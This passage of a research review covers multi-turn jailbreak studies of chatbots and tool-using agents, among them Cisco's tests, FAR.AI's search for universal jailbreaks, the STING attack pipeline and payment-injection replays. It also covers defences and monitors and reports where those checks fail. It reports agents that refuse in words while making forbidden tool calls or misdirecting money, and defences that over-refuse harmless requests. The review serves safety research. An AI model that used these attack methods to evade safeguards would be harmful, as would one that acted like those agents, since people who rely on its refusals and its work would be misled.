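GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Using one model for both roles makes errors harder to notice, though Chang and colleagues present it as a source of objectivity. If the model misinterprets a harmful aim, it may write a poor attack and then accept a poor answer. Because the model is old, its attacks probably missed failures that a stronger model would have found. Its judgments could have been wrong in either direction, and the paper reports no comparison with human labels. We can't tell whether the 92.78 percent for Mistral Large 2 is too high or too low.

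The most effective strategies also differed between the two Cisco studies. Averaged over the eight open-weight models, role-play was the least effective of the five strategies, at about 62 percent, although the best was only four points higher. Among the 15 closed models, role-play was the most effective, at 29.89 percent, and gradual escalation the least, at 20.04 percent. It would therefore be a poor plan to defend other models mainly against the top strategy from one study.

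#### Do developers' priorities explain the gaps?

Chang and colleagues suggest that developers who prioritise capability produce models with larger gaps than developers who stress safety. They point to Google's Gemma 3 1B, which had by far the smallest gap. Cisco repeated the argument after its study of closed models.

There is little evidence that a developer's general attitude to safety explains these differences. Gemma 3 1B has only 1 billion parameters, against 70 billion for the Llama model, so it may have failed to supply harmful material because it couldn't follow the conversation or didn't know the answer. Single-prompt attacks also succeeded against it more often than against Phi-4, GLM-4.5-Air or GPT-oss-20b, which leaves less room for a large rise. In the later study, Gemini 3 Pro, another Google model, had the largest rise, so Google's attitude to safety can't easily explain both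 results.

### The July 2026 biology test

In a later test, Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained information about biological weapons, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026).

The article's headline figure, that success rates "hit 88%", matches the 88.30 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast in the May study. That study covered topics ranging from profanity to piracy, so the figure should not be read as a success rate for biological questions. The biology result shows that such conversations can succeed against all three chatbots, but not how often they do.

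An attack's success does not show how useful the information would be to an attacker. Constantin also reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A developer that responds to multi-turn failures by refusing more biological questions may therefore make the model less useful to people who deal with outbreaks, even though its results would improve on a test that measures only attack success.

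### The price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in California, published results in the same week that look more reassuring for two developers. It measures how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works reliably. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75 percent of the requests in one field of harm. The five fields are chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

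The researchers collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources, which combine in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Every combination went through three rounds in each field:

1. It had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests.
2. It then had to succeed on at least 12 of 24 different requests.
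3. It finally had to succeed on at least 54 of all 72 requests in the field.

This funnel saves money because most combinations fail in the first round. The researchers tested the models in June and July 2026, with these results for the four flagships:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Estimated cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
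| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and searches at random. Timm and colleagues describe them as a measure of relative difficulty, since an attacker without that software would face other costs. Skill greatly raises the success rate. For Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6 percent of the random ones.

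FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), makes a stronger claim than the technical report. It states that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding an attack that is universal in at least one field, and even the expert had no combination that was universal in biology.

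#### What it means that two models held

Jailbreaks may exist even if a test finds none. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share of working combinations is probably below 0.3 percent (with 95 percent confidence), but that could still be as many as 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. Because of this uncertainty, the $14,000 figure is a lower limit on the likely cost of finding a universal jailbreak by this method, if one exists.

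The attacks were also static. Some sent a follow-up after the target's first reply, but Timm and colleagues wrote those messages in advance. They excluded methods that search for a weakness by adapting to the target's replies, mainly because of their cost, though they expect such methods to be particularly effective against the strongest models. The results therefore don't show how Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would do against adaptive attacks.

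This explains how FAR.AI could find no universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT models in the same month that Cisco's researchers reportedly got past Claude's and ChatGPT's safeguards. For their biology test, Cisco's researchers needed a conversation that worked, while FAR.AI needed a fixed attack that worked on three quarters of a long list of requests. A model could fail in many conversations and still have no universal jailbreak if each failure required a different approach.

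#### How the judge affects the count

FAR.AI used GPT-5.4 Mini to score each reply for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and counted a success only if all three scores were high enough. On 600 replies that people had also labelled, this automated judge wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the safe ones and missed 23.6 percent of the successful jailbreaks. These errors make the 75 percent threshold stricter than it looks. With the formula given earlier for judge errors, the true success rate $\alpha$ that produces a measured rate of 75 percent is

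$$0.764\,\alpha + 0.023\,(1-\alpha) = 0.75, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.98$$

If the judge made errors at the same rate everywhere, a combination would have to succeed on about 98 percent of requests to count as universal. A combination that actually succeeded on 85 percent would score about 65 percent and would not qualify.

In biology, the judge missed a third of the jailbreaks. These misses can't have been spread evenly, because then even an attack that worked on every request would score only about 67 percent, and the expert's combinations included ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. The judge probably misses borderline successes more often than obvious ones. The fall from ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 to zero on Grok 4.5 could partly reflect replies that were harder for the judge to recognise, as well as better safeguards. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that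 they may have missed jailbreaks, but found no sign that the errors changed the ranking of the models.

#### Agreement between the two groups

Cisco's and FAR.AI's reports cover different models and measure different things, but both found the Claude and GPT models harder to break than the Gemini and Grok models. Cisco used adaptive conversations on many subjects, while FAR.AI used fixed attacks on a few dangerous ones, so a quirk of one test is unlikely to explain this result. The evidence that these developers' models differed in robustness in mid-2026 is therefore stronger than the evidence for any specific rate in either report.

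Timm and colleagues attribute the difference to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. They tested each model together with its safeguards, so their results don't show how much each layer contributed.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers have access to their models before release and can test them on real conversations, which outside groups rarely see. However, their published results are hard to compare with Cisco's or FAR.AI's because the tests use different requests and measures.

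In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on challenging requests from real use and from human red-teamers. OpenAI found that Astra responded more safely to harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. The improvement extended to severe cases in which the danger emerges from the wider context and is not stated in any single request. Multi-turn tests target such cases, though the context can also come from a long document or a user's instructions.

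Comparing a new model with the previous one shows whether the developer is making progress, but not how the model compares with a competitor's. FAR.AI gives this limitation as one reason for creating the leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol is at least a demanding baseline, because it was one of the two models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak.

The choice of requests can also favour the newer model. If OpenAI picked requests on which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, some of those failures would have been due to chance, so even GPT-5.6 Sol would do better if retested on the same requests.

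OpenAI's measures also vary between its own reports. The 91.3 percent for self-harm in the GPT-5.5 Instant system card is the share of replies that followed the policy, while Cisco reports the share of attacks that succeed. One can't be converted into the other without knowing how the failures are distributed across conversations. If every conversation had ten replies and 8.7 percent of all replies broke the policy, the share of conversations with at least one violation could be anywhere from 9 to 87 percent. OpenAI's simulated users represent people in distress, while Cisco's attacker tries to obtain forbidden material.

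System cards also report capability evaluations, which a reader could mistake for tests of refusal. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, describes them as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models the company had released. These evaluations measure what the models can do when they comply with requests. Greater capability raises the possible harm from a successful jailbreak, but it does not show how often multi-turn attacks succeed.

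A good result in a developer's own tests has the same limitation as FAR.AI's zeros. In September 2026, OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI was referring to its alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as intended, but the point applies equally to jailbreak tests.

Independent results also become outdated quickly. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, five weeks after FAR.AI released its results for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither FAR.AI's July report nor Cisco's May study covers the newer model. Anyone choosing a model soon after its release may have only the developer's figures for it and independent figures for its predecessor.

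## Multi-turn tests of agents that use tools

The tests described so far score what the target writes. An agent can also issue commands, known as tool calls, which software carries out to search a database, send an email or move money. If the restaurant's assistant could open the kitchen's files and send email, the tester could get it to email the recipe to an outside address without having it describe the sauce in the conversation. One turn may contain several tool calls between the tester's message and the agent's reply, and the tester often sees only the reply.

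An attack in such a test succeeds if the assistant completes the harmful task. The assistant might send the file and then write a polite refusal, or it might agree to help and attach the wrong file. A judge that reads only the text would get both cases wrong.

### Refusals that don't stop the action

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models simulated tools in fields such as medicine and finance. Software separately checked the tool calls for forbidden actions and the final reply for a refusal. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs but also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79 percent). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 7 percent.

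Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the action as simultaneous, but they scored the reply that came after all the tool calls, so some models may have looked up the data first and then declined to pass it on. In most of the fields, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden. Looking up a record is less serious than sending it out, though in a hospital or a bank the lookup alone may break the rules.

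In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) sent five open models matched requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10 to 52 percent of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the matched version. That version named specific tools, so the wording changed as well as the setting. Command R 7B had the lowest rate because it rarely used its tools. It called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

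Refusal rates are still somewhat informative. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agents that didn't refuse a harmful task generally went on to do real harm. The main exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which also had the lowest task-completion scores. An agent can look safe because it can't complete the task, so a test needs to separate refused tasks from failed ones.

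### STING and the completion score

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, built an adaptive multi-turn test for agents called STING. It uses 44 harmful behaviours from AgentHarm, a public benchmark of malicious tasks for agents. Each comes in four versions, with more or less detail and with or without the names of the tools, which makes 176 prompts. An attack runs as follows:

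1. A strategist model, Gemini 3 Pro, divides the task into phases and invents a harmless-looking user to pursue them.
2. An attacker model, Qwen3-Next, writes a message for the current phase.
3. One judge checks whether the agent refused. If it didn't, another judge checks whether the phase is complete.
4. The attacker either moves to the next phase or tries again with the judges' feedback.

Each prompt gets up to ten strategies, and each strategy gets up to ten turns. An attack succeeds when the agent completes every phase, and the test then moves to the next prompt.

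The main result is a completion score. For each task, AgentHarm has hand-written checks, such as whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and with suitable details. If $g_{i,s}$ is the agent's score on prompt $i$ under strategy $s$, the reported figure for $N$ prompts and up to $S$ strategies is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{s \le S}\, g_{i,s}$$

An agent that does half of every task and one that does all of half the tasks would both score about 50 percent. These are the completion scores in English:

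| Target | Single prompt | STING, 5 strategies | STING, 10 strategies | X-Teaming, 5 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1% | 67.8% | 72.7% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31.2% | 57.2% | 61.8% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3% | 29.7% | 34.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0% | 28.0% | 32.3% | 2.2% |

The score roughly doubled for three of the five models. Gemini's five-point rise is within the margin of error, about six points each way for both scores. Gemini was the easiest target for a single prompt, but DeepSeek and Qwen3-Next were easier targets under STING.

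The comparison gives STING a large advantage because it keeps the best of up to ten strategies, while the single prompt gets one try. Cutting the strategies from ten to five lowered the scores by only three to five points, so most of the gain came from the first five. The scores don't show how much a single strategy achieves, and no control group repeated the single prompt. The 38-point rise for Qwen3-Next is probably due in part to the conversation or the planning, but the experiment can't show how much.

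X-Teaming, a chatbot attack, did worse than the plain prompt on every target. Talokar and colleagues gave it the same tools but used Qwen3-Next for all its planning, while STING plans with the stronger Gemini 3 Pro. The weaker planner explains only part of the gap between the two attacks. With a smaller Qwen model as its strategist and a weaker attacker and judges, STING still scored 55.7 percent on Qwen3-Next in English, twice X-Teaming's score. X-Teaming also stops once its own judge reports success, and a judge built for chat may count a helpful answer as success before the agent has done anything. A tester who reused a chat attack could therefore badly underestimate what an agent will do.

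#### Attack success and completion can disagree

STING also produces an attack success rate (ASR), the share of prompts for which at least one strategy completed every phase. In English it was 85 percent for Qwen3-Next, 60 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 44 percent for GPT-5.1. Each rate was well above the model's completion score, partly because an agent can sometimes satisfy a phase from its own knowledge, without calling the tools that AgentHarm's checks require. Conversely, an agent sometimes makes the right calls but gets output that doesn't serve the attacker's purpose.

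In English, the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next scored eight points lower on completion than the ordinary version, but its attack success rate (ASR) was two points higher. Either measure alone gives an incomplete picture of whether reasoning made the agent safer.

Talokar and colleagues publish no refusal rates by model or language, because STING uses refusals only to guide the attacker's next message. People who checked a sample of conversations in Urdu and Telugu found that the refusal judge had missed 29 percent of refusals. Few of these misses should have caused an attack to be wrongly counted as a success, because the other judge still had to find the phase complete, and that judge made almost no errors in the sample used to check it.

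### Seven languages with tools

In chat, Singhania and colleagues had found much higher failure rates in Hindi and Japanese than in English. Talokar and colleagues tested three agents in seven languages, with these results for STING (completion score first, then ASR):

| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.6% / 85.2% | 33.8% / 44.3% | 50.9% / 59.7% |
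| Chinese | 75.1% / 85.2% | 31.8% / 46.6% | 51.0% / 60.2% |
| French | 72.0% / 89.2% | 37.6% / 50.6% | 50.6% / 64.2% |
| Ukrainian | 75.0% / 84.7% | 37.0% / 50.6% | 51.8% / 65.9% |
| Hindi | 77.6% / 83.0% | 39.8% / 52.8% | 53.2% / 65.3% |
| Urdu | 76.4% / 88.6% | 36.5% / 46.6% | 53.1% / 68.8% |
| Telugu | 74.1% / 80.1% | 40.5% / 49.4% | 51.2% / 61.4% |
| Best of all seven | 90.8% / 98.9% | 56.9% / 77.3% | 68.4% / 81.8% |

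The pattern seen in chat mostly disappears. Completion scores vary by less than nine points across languages for every model, and Urdu and Telugu, for which models have the least training text, aren't consistently the worst. The pattern persists more weakly in the ASR, which is lowest in English for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini.

Talokar and colleagues tested these differences with a method from survival analysis. The hazard is the chance that a strategy succeeds when all earlier ones have failed, and the hazard ratio divides it by the hazard for the same request in English. Gemini was significantly easier to break in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, and Qwen3-Next was significantly harder to break in Hindi and Telugu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language.

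The agents completed harmless tasks about equally well in all seven languages, so poor tool use in some of them is unlikely to have hidden a weakness in safety. The language of the plans also mattered little. Gemini 3 Pro wrote them in English, and using plans written in French, Hindi or Telugu instead changed the completion scores by at most 2.2 points.

The tools may not have caused the change, because the chat experiment used models from 2024 and newer ones may have better safety training outside English. Running the same three models through a multilingual chat test would separate the two explanations. In the last row of the table, the attacker also has seven times as many strategies, so some of the rise would appear even if all of them were in English.

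### One attempt with real tools

Multi-turn tests of agents go back at least to *HAICOSYSTEM* (2024), in which GPT-4-turbo agents did worse in conversation than on single prompts for two of three collections of attacks. In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison that also avoids most of STING's budget problem. They gave agents real tools, including a web browser and a database, and presented each of 365 harmful tasks once as a single prompt and once as a prepared sequence, averaging 3.19 turns. A judge marked each task as completed, rejected or failed, and only completed tasks counted towards the ASR.

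The ASR rose for all six models, by 16 points on average, with increases ranging from 8.8 points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 27.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Extra attempts can't easily explain the rise, because a rejection at any turn counted as a rejection of the whole task. The multi-turn version therefore gave the agent more chances to refuse and the tester no retries.

The rewriting might explain the higher attack success rate (ASR). About 70 percent of the sequences belong to a category called addition, which puts an extra layer between the agent and the harmful request, and a single prompt with the same disguise might have worked too. But in a smaller test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ASR also rose when the researchers inserted unrelated tasks between the original turns, which suggests that conversation length has some effect on its own.

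Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACT-Bench*, likewise found that agents can fail more often after unrelated work. A simulated customer tries to talk a shop's agent into breaking a written policy that only the agent can see. When the customer first completed an honest, unrelated task in the same conversation, the failure rate rose by 17 percent on average across six models. In Jordan's chat experiment, by contrast, one harmless exchange lowered compliance in all nine models.

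The two studies count different things, however. An agent fails in *TACT-Bench* if it calls a forbidden tool or leaves the shop's database in an incorrect state. Some scenarios include a legitimate request that the agent should still carry out, so an agent that refuses everything can fail too. A rise in the *TACT-Bench* failure rate may therefore reflect both successful manipulation and ordinary confusion in a longer conversation. *X-AgentRed* (2026), another adaptive test, doesn't count harmless failure to finish a task.

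### One technique in a payment test

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested 14 models by replaying 4,371 attacks that people had written during a public contest. Participants had competed for a share of $6,500 in prizes by trying to get an agent at a simulated bank to make transfers that its policy forbade. The single-turn replay contained only the attacker's final message, and the multi-turn replay contained all of the attacker's messages in order.

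The study records a payment request, a successful payment and a payment to a forbidden recipient as separate events. In one bank configuration, 79.4 percent of the 34,972 runs contained a payment request, but only 25 runs sent money to a forbidden recipient. The policy there allowed documented payments to one approved address, so counting requests as successful attacks would have made nearly every model appear vulnerable.

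Software read the outcome from the tool calls. Two model judges also read the transcripts, and one of them found only 64.4 percent of the forbidden payments that the software had confirmed. These are the forbidden payments by category of attack, in the three configurations where the policy allowed some recipients and barred the rest:

| Category | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| JSON injection | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
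| Authority claim | 5 of 18,885 | 13 of 17,666 |
| Direct transfer | 1 of 13,188 | 3 of 12,730 |
| Prompt injection | 1 of 1,358 | 1 of 1,341 |
| Capability self-registration | 2 of 210 | 1 of 204 |
| Four other categories | 0 of 3,499 | 0 of 3,394 |

Adding up the rows gives the overall increase, with JSON injection on the left and without it on the right:

$$\frac{130/37{,}518}{10/39{,}324} \approx 13.6 \qquad\qquad \frac{18/35{,}335}{9/37{,}140} \approx 2.1$$

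Overall, these agents were nearly 14 times as likely to misdirect money in conversation, but one category accounts for most of that difference. The other categories together had 18 forbidden payments with conversation and 9 without it, in more than 35,000 runs each. Even that doubling may be due to chance, because the runs are far from independent. All 140 forbidden payments came from 24 of the 790 contest sessions, and a single session produced 67 of them.

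Nearly all the successful JSON injections came from a group of 103 similar attempts, made in eight sessions, that worked on seven of the 14 models. Judging by the number of runs, about 65 of these attempts had their essential text in an earlier message, which the single-turn replay left out. Part of the difference between the multi-turn and single-turn results therefore comes from replaying incomplete attacks. When the essential text was in the final message, only 1 of 532 single-turn runs succeeded, so the missing text probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

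Uchibeke concludes that a few similar attacks can produce an average multi-turn increase, and recommends reporting results by technique. Uchibeke warns against applying the finding to multi-turn attacks in general, because the study covers one domain and counts payments, while most earlier work counts refusals. The multi-turn replay also follows a fixed script, and an attacker who adapted to each model might have gained more from conversation in the other categories.

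Uchibeke founded the company that makes a payment check evaluated in the same study. This competing interest matters less for the comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks, which others can recompute from the released data.

Not all tests show this concentration. In the real-tool test by Li and colleagues, multi-turn ASR ranged only from 67.9 to 73.7 percent across four attack categories, so no single category was responsible for the high average.

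## What multi-turn tests show about defences

By mid-2024, developers of several new defences were reporting that automated single-prompt attacks almost never succeeded. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced human red-teamers attack four such defences through an ordinary chat interface. The red-teamers broke each defence on more than half of the requests.

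All four defences are modified versions of Llama 3 8B. One uses circuit breakers, and CYGNET is a commercial relative of it from Gray Swan. LAT trains the model to refuse even when something disturbs its internal representations. DERTA trains it to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful reply. The test used 240 HarmBench requests:

| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of the automated attacks | Human conversation |
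|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

The study's best-known claim is that people succeeded more than 70 percent of the time against defences with single-digit rates under automated attack. That fits LAT and CYGNET, but not circuit breakers, which resisted people better, or DERTA, which was already weak against the six automated attacks. CYGNET's zero success rates under automated attack come from its developers' own tests, which may have used a different system prompt, so they aren't strictly comparable with the human result. Still, CYGNET looked safer than circuit breakers under automated attack, but people broke it more easily.

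### People, turns and time

Besides being human, the testers could hold a conversation, which the automated attacks could not, and they had longer to work on each request. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison.

The study didn't test an automated conversational attack because the code for Crescendo wasn't yet public. Bullwinkel and colleagues later ran Crescendo against circuit breakers and broke the defence about as often as the human testers had, though they used different requests and a different judge. Human attackers therefore don't seem to be essential for breaking this defence.

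The testing also included no group limited to one message. Nearly 92 percent of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, but the testers had no reason to use fewer turns, so this doesn't show how many attacks needed more than one. Conversation may not be essential, since Hughes and colleagues got past the circuit-breaker defence about as often with many repeated single prompts.

Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request. A second tester started afresh if the first had only partly succeeded, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average. The automated attacks ran at their default settings, which limit the number of steps rather than the time, so nobody knows how they would have done with an equally extensive search.

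The human results are therefore good evidence that the defences were weaker than they appeared in their developers' tests, but they don't measure the effect of conversation. They may understate what a real attacker could do, since a determined one could spend days on a single request.

The study didn't measure wrongful refusals, but the testers complained about them. One wrote that a general question about what doctors do could make a defended model produce gibberish. Another would have avoided using any of the models because they were "all TOO safe".

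Li and colleagues compiled the successful conversations into the MHJ collection. They released the testers' 2,912 messages without the models' replies, so researchers who later test a defence with MHJ replay fixed messages that aren't adapted to that defence.

### Safety training on conversations

One defence is to train the target model on multi-turn attacks. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to refuse harmful requests using 1,680 multi-turn safety dialogues. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 58.5 to 19.5 percent, and Crescendo's fell from 34 to 8 percent.

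The training also made the model refuse many more harmless prompts. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, wrongful refusals rose from 6.8 to 27.2 percent, and on PHTest, a similar set, from 13.7 to 57.3 percent. Lu and colleagues point out that such a model can achieve a low attack success rate just by refusing almost every prompt on a sensitive subject. The training dialogues came from the same earlier paper as ActorAttack, so that attack is a favourable test for the model.

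X-Boundary trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful exchanges well apart from those of borderline but harmless ones. This training reduced ActorAttack's success rate to 16.5 percent, and the model's wrongful refusal rate on XSTest was only 8.4 percent. The wrongful refusal rate on PHTest, however, doubled to 28.7 percent.

Ma and colleagues compared several training methods on identical data. They trained one version of their own assess-and-decide method by checking the model's decision against the known answer, and another by having a classifier judge the reply. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with XSB as another set of harmless prompts:

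| Training | Safe on AdvBench attacks | Safe on MHJ | Refused on XSTest | Refused on XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Examples of safe replies | 69.4% | 55.1% | 14.0% | 45.6% |
| X-Boundary | 97.9% | 52.0% | 16.8% | 50.3% |
| Decision, checked by a rule | 98.8% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Decision, checked by a classifier | 96.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% |

The last three methods nearly eliminated unsafe replies to the AdvBench attacks, which belong to the same five attack families as the training data, but 29 to 48 percent of the MHJ conversations still succeeded. A developer who tested only against familiar automated attacks would have thought the problem almost solved. Even MHJ wasn't wholly new to these models, because two of the five training families came from the MHJ study's list of tactics.

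X-Boundary's low rate of wrongful refusals didn't carry over to this test, which used different training data and a different version of Llama. On XSB, the three strongest defences refused half or more of the harmless prompts.

The explicit decision seems to matter a good deal. When Ma and colleagues removed it but kept the assessment, the model did worse on MHJ than with no defence at all. But they replayed all the attacks from scripts and acknowledge that they didn't test adaptive attackers. An attacker who could respond to each refusal would probably lower the safe rates.

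### Seven attacks on the same defences

Attacks that respond to the defended model are a harder test. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with different defences against seven multi-turn attacks, using 120 harmful requests. Their own defence, also called TRACE, is another form of safety training. Before each reply, the model lists signs of manipulation in the conversation, scores a harmless and a hostile reading of the user's intent, and chooses to answer, answer cautiously or refuse.

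| Defence | How it works | Average attack success | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | separate classifier, reads the dialogue | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| NBF | filter that tracks the state of the dialogue | 50.6% | 87.5% |
| X-Guard | training on multi-turn attacks | 44.4% | 87.5% |
| Red-Queen-Guard | training on multi-turn attacks | 37.5% | 78.8% |
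| STAIR | training to reason about safety | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | training to reason about the conversation | 14.5% | 93.3% |

TRACE is the only defence in the table that reduced attack success substantially without answering fewer harmless prompts. Its training data included 600 conversations on sensitive but harmless subjects, which probably helped it keep answering such prompts. The extra reasoning averaged about 250 tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 520 under attack.

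Results varied widely between attacks, which the averages do not show. X-Guard and X-Teaming have the same developers, yet X-Teaming still succeeded against X-Guard 58.3 percent of the time. Red-Queen-Guard cut X-Teaming's success rate from 90.8 to 30.8 percent, but cut that of another attack, ICON, only from 86.7 to 80.0 percent.

The TRACE defence was trained on conversations from five of the seven attacks, and it reduced their average success rate by 84 percent, from 79.0 to 12.5 percent. It also worked on the two attacks that were new to it, though less well, reducing their average success rate by 70 percent, from 64.6 to 19.6 percent.

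Miah and colleagues also measured how much effort each successful jailbreak took. With $\bar b$ as the average number of turns or tries spent per request, the cost of one success is

$$\hat c = \frac{\bar b}{\mathrm{ASR}}$$

They divide this by the cost against the undefended model. TRACE increased the cost by a factor of 3 to 122, depending on the attack. The factor of 122 is for ICON, which succeeded on two of 120 requests (1.7 percent), so one more or fewer success would change it greatly.

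Repeated attempts still help the attacker. AutoDAN-Turbo, the automated single-prompt attack, broke TRACE on 11.7 percent of requests within three attempts and on 38.3 percent within ten. The undefended model's rates were 67.5 and 90.8 percent.

The seven attacks adapted to the model's replies, but nobody had redesigned them to defeat TRACE. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew which signs the model checks for could write prompts that avoid those signs. They also ran the comparison themselves, so an independent test would be useful.

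### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of classifiers separate from the target model. One classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output, but neither checked both together. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking text, or get the model to answer in coded language that meant little without the question.

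*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier that Anthropic built. It checks the prompt, then checks the reply in small batches as the model generates it, with the conversation as context. This lets it stop a harmful answer before the model finishes it.

Human red-teamers attacked the guarded models for bounties and could adapt to whatever the system blocked. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers, and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate per query fell by about half, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

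The exchange classifier also used 50 percent more compute than the older pair. The production version first screens exchanges with a probe, a classifier that needs very little compute because it uses the target's internal representations. The probe passes only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 percent of traffic, to a larger classifier. The whole system uses 3.5 percent as much compute as the older pair. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no attack that got the target to answer all eight questions in that much detail.

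In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the production system flagged 0.05 percent of queries. Some of those were presumably real attacks, so the share of wrongful refusals was lower. This rate isn't comparable to the roughly 20 percent on XSTest, because XSTest consists entirely of prompts chosen to provoke mistakes, while most real queries are clearly harmless. The system also covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a classifier for every kind of harm would probably stop more harmless conversations.

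Like FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks, the vulnerability count in Cunningham and colleagues' tests leaves out conversations that extracted only one dangerous answer.

#### More history doesn't always help

A classifier has to be able to use the extra context. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, compared seven classifiers on multi-turn attacks, including the small version of Llama Guard 3 with and without the conversation history. They set each threshold so that the classifier would wrongly stop 5 percent of harmless conversations. The table shows the share of attacks that still got through, along with the result for the researchers' own method, Conf-Guard:

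| Attack conversations | Llama Guard, latest turn | Llama Guard, with history | Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ, ordinary target | 40.7% | 37.2% | 19.8% |
| MHJ, very compliant target | 68.5% | 69.7% | 47.2% |
| Written by Gemini | 22.6% | 60.6% | 10.1% |
| Written by GPT-4.1 | 22.1% | 42.8% | 3.8% |

When given the conversation history, Llama Guard missed about twice as many of the GPT-4.1 attacks and nearly three times as many of the Gemini ones. The history made little difference on MHJ, though these tests were small (the percentages are consistent with 86 and 89 conversations). Harmless earlier turns may make Llama Guard more likely to judge a harmful reply harmless, much as they did with the classifier that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained on Llama's internal representations.

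MHJ was again the hardest test. The attacker models wrote their conversations before any classifier screened them, so these results don't show what happens when an attacker adjusts to being blocked.

### Monitors that follow a conversation

Conf-Guard gives the conversation a new score after every turn and ends it before the user sees the reply if the score is too low. The score combines an existing classifier's verdict with a measure of how unusual the latest turn is compared with ordinary chats. With $H_t$ as the conversation so far, the rule is to stop at the first turn where

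$$s(H_t) \le \lambda$$

The developer chooses the share of attacks to block, $\gamma$, and uses $n$ known attack conversations to set the threshold $\lambda$. This is the most permissive threshold that stops at least $(n+1)\gamma$ of them before the user sees an unsafe reply. With 60 known attacks and a target of 90 percent, it must stop at least 55, since $61 \times 0.9 = 54.9$. A new attack then has at least a 90 percent chance of being stopped in time.

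This guarantee depends on new attacks resembling the known ones. When Zhang and colleagues tested attack strategies left out of the calibration, the guarantee held in most cases but not all. It also doesn't limit wrongful refusals, because a monitor that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it.

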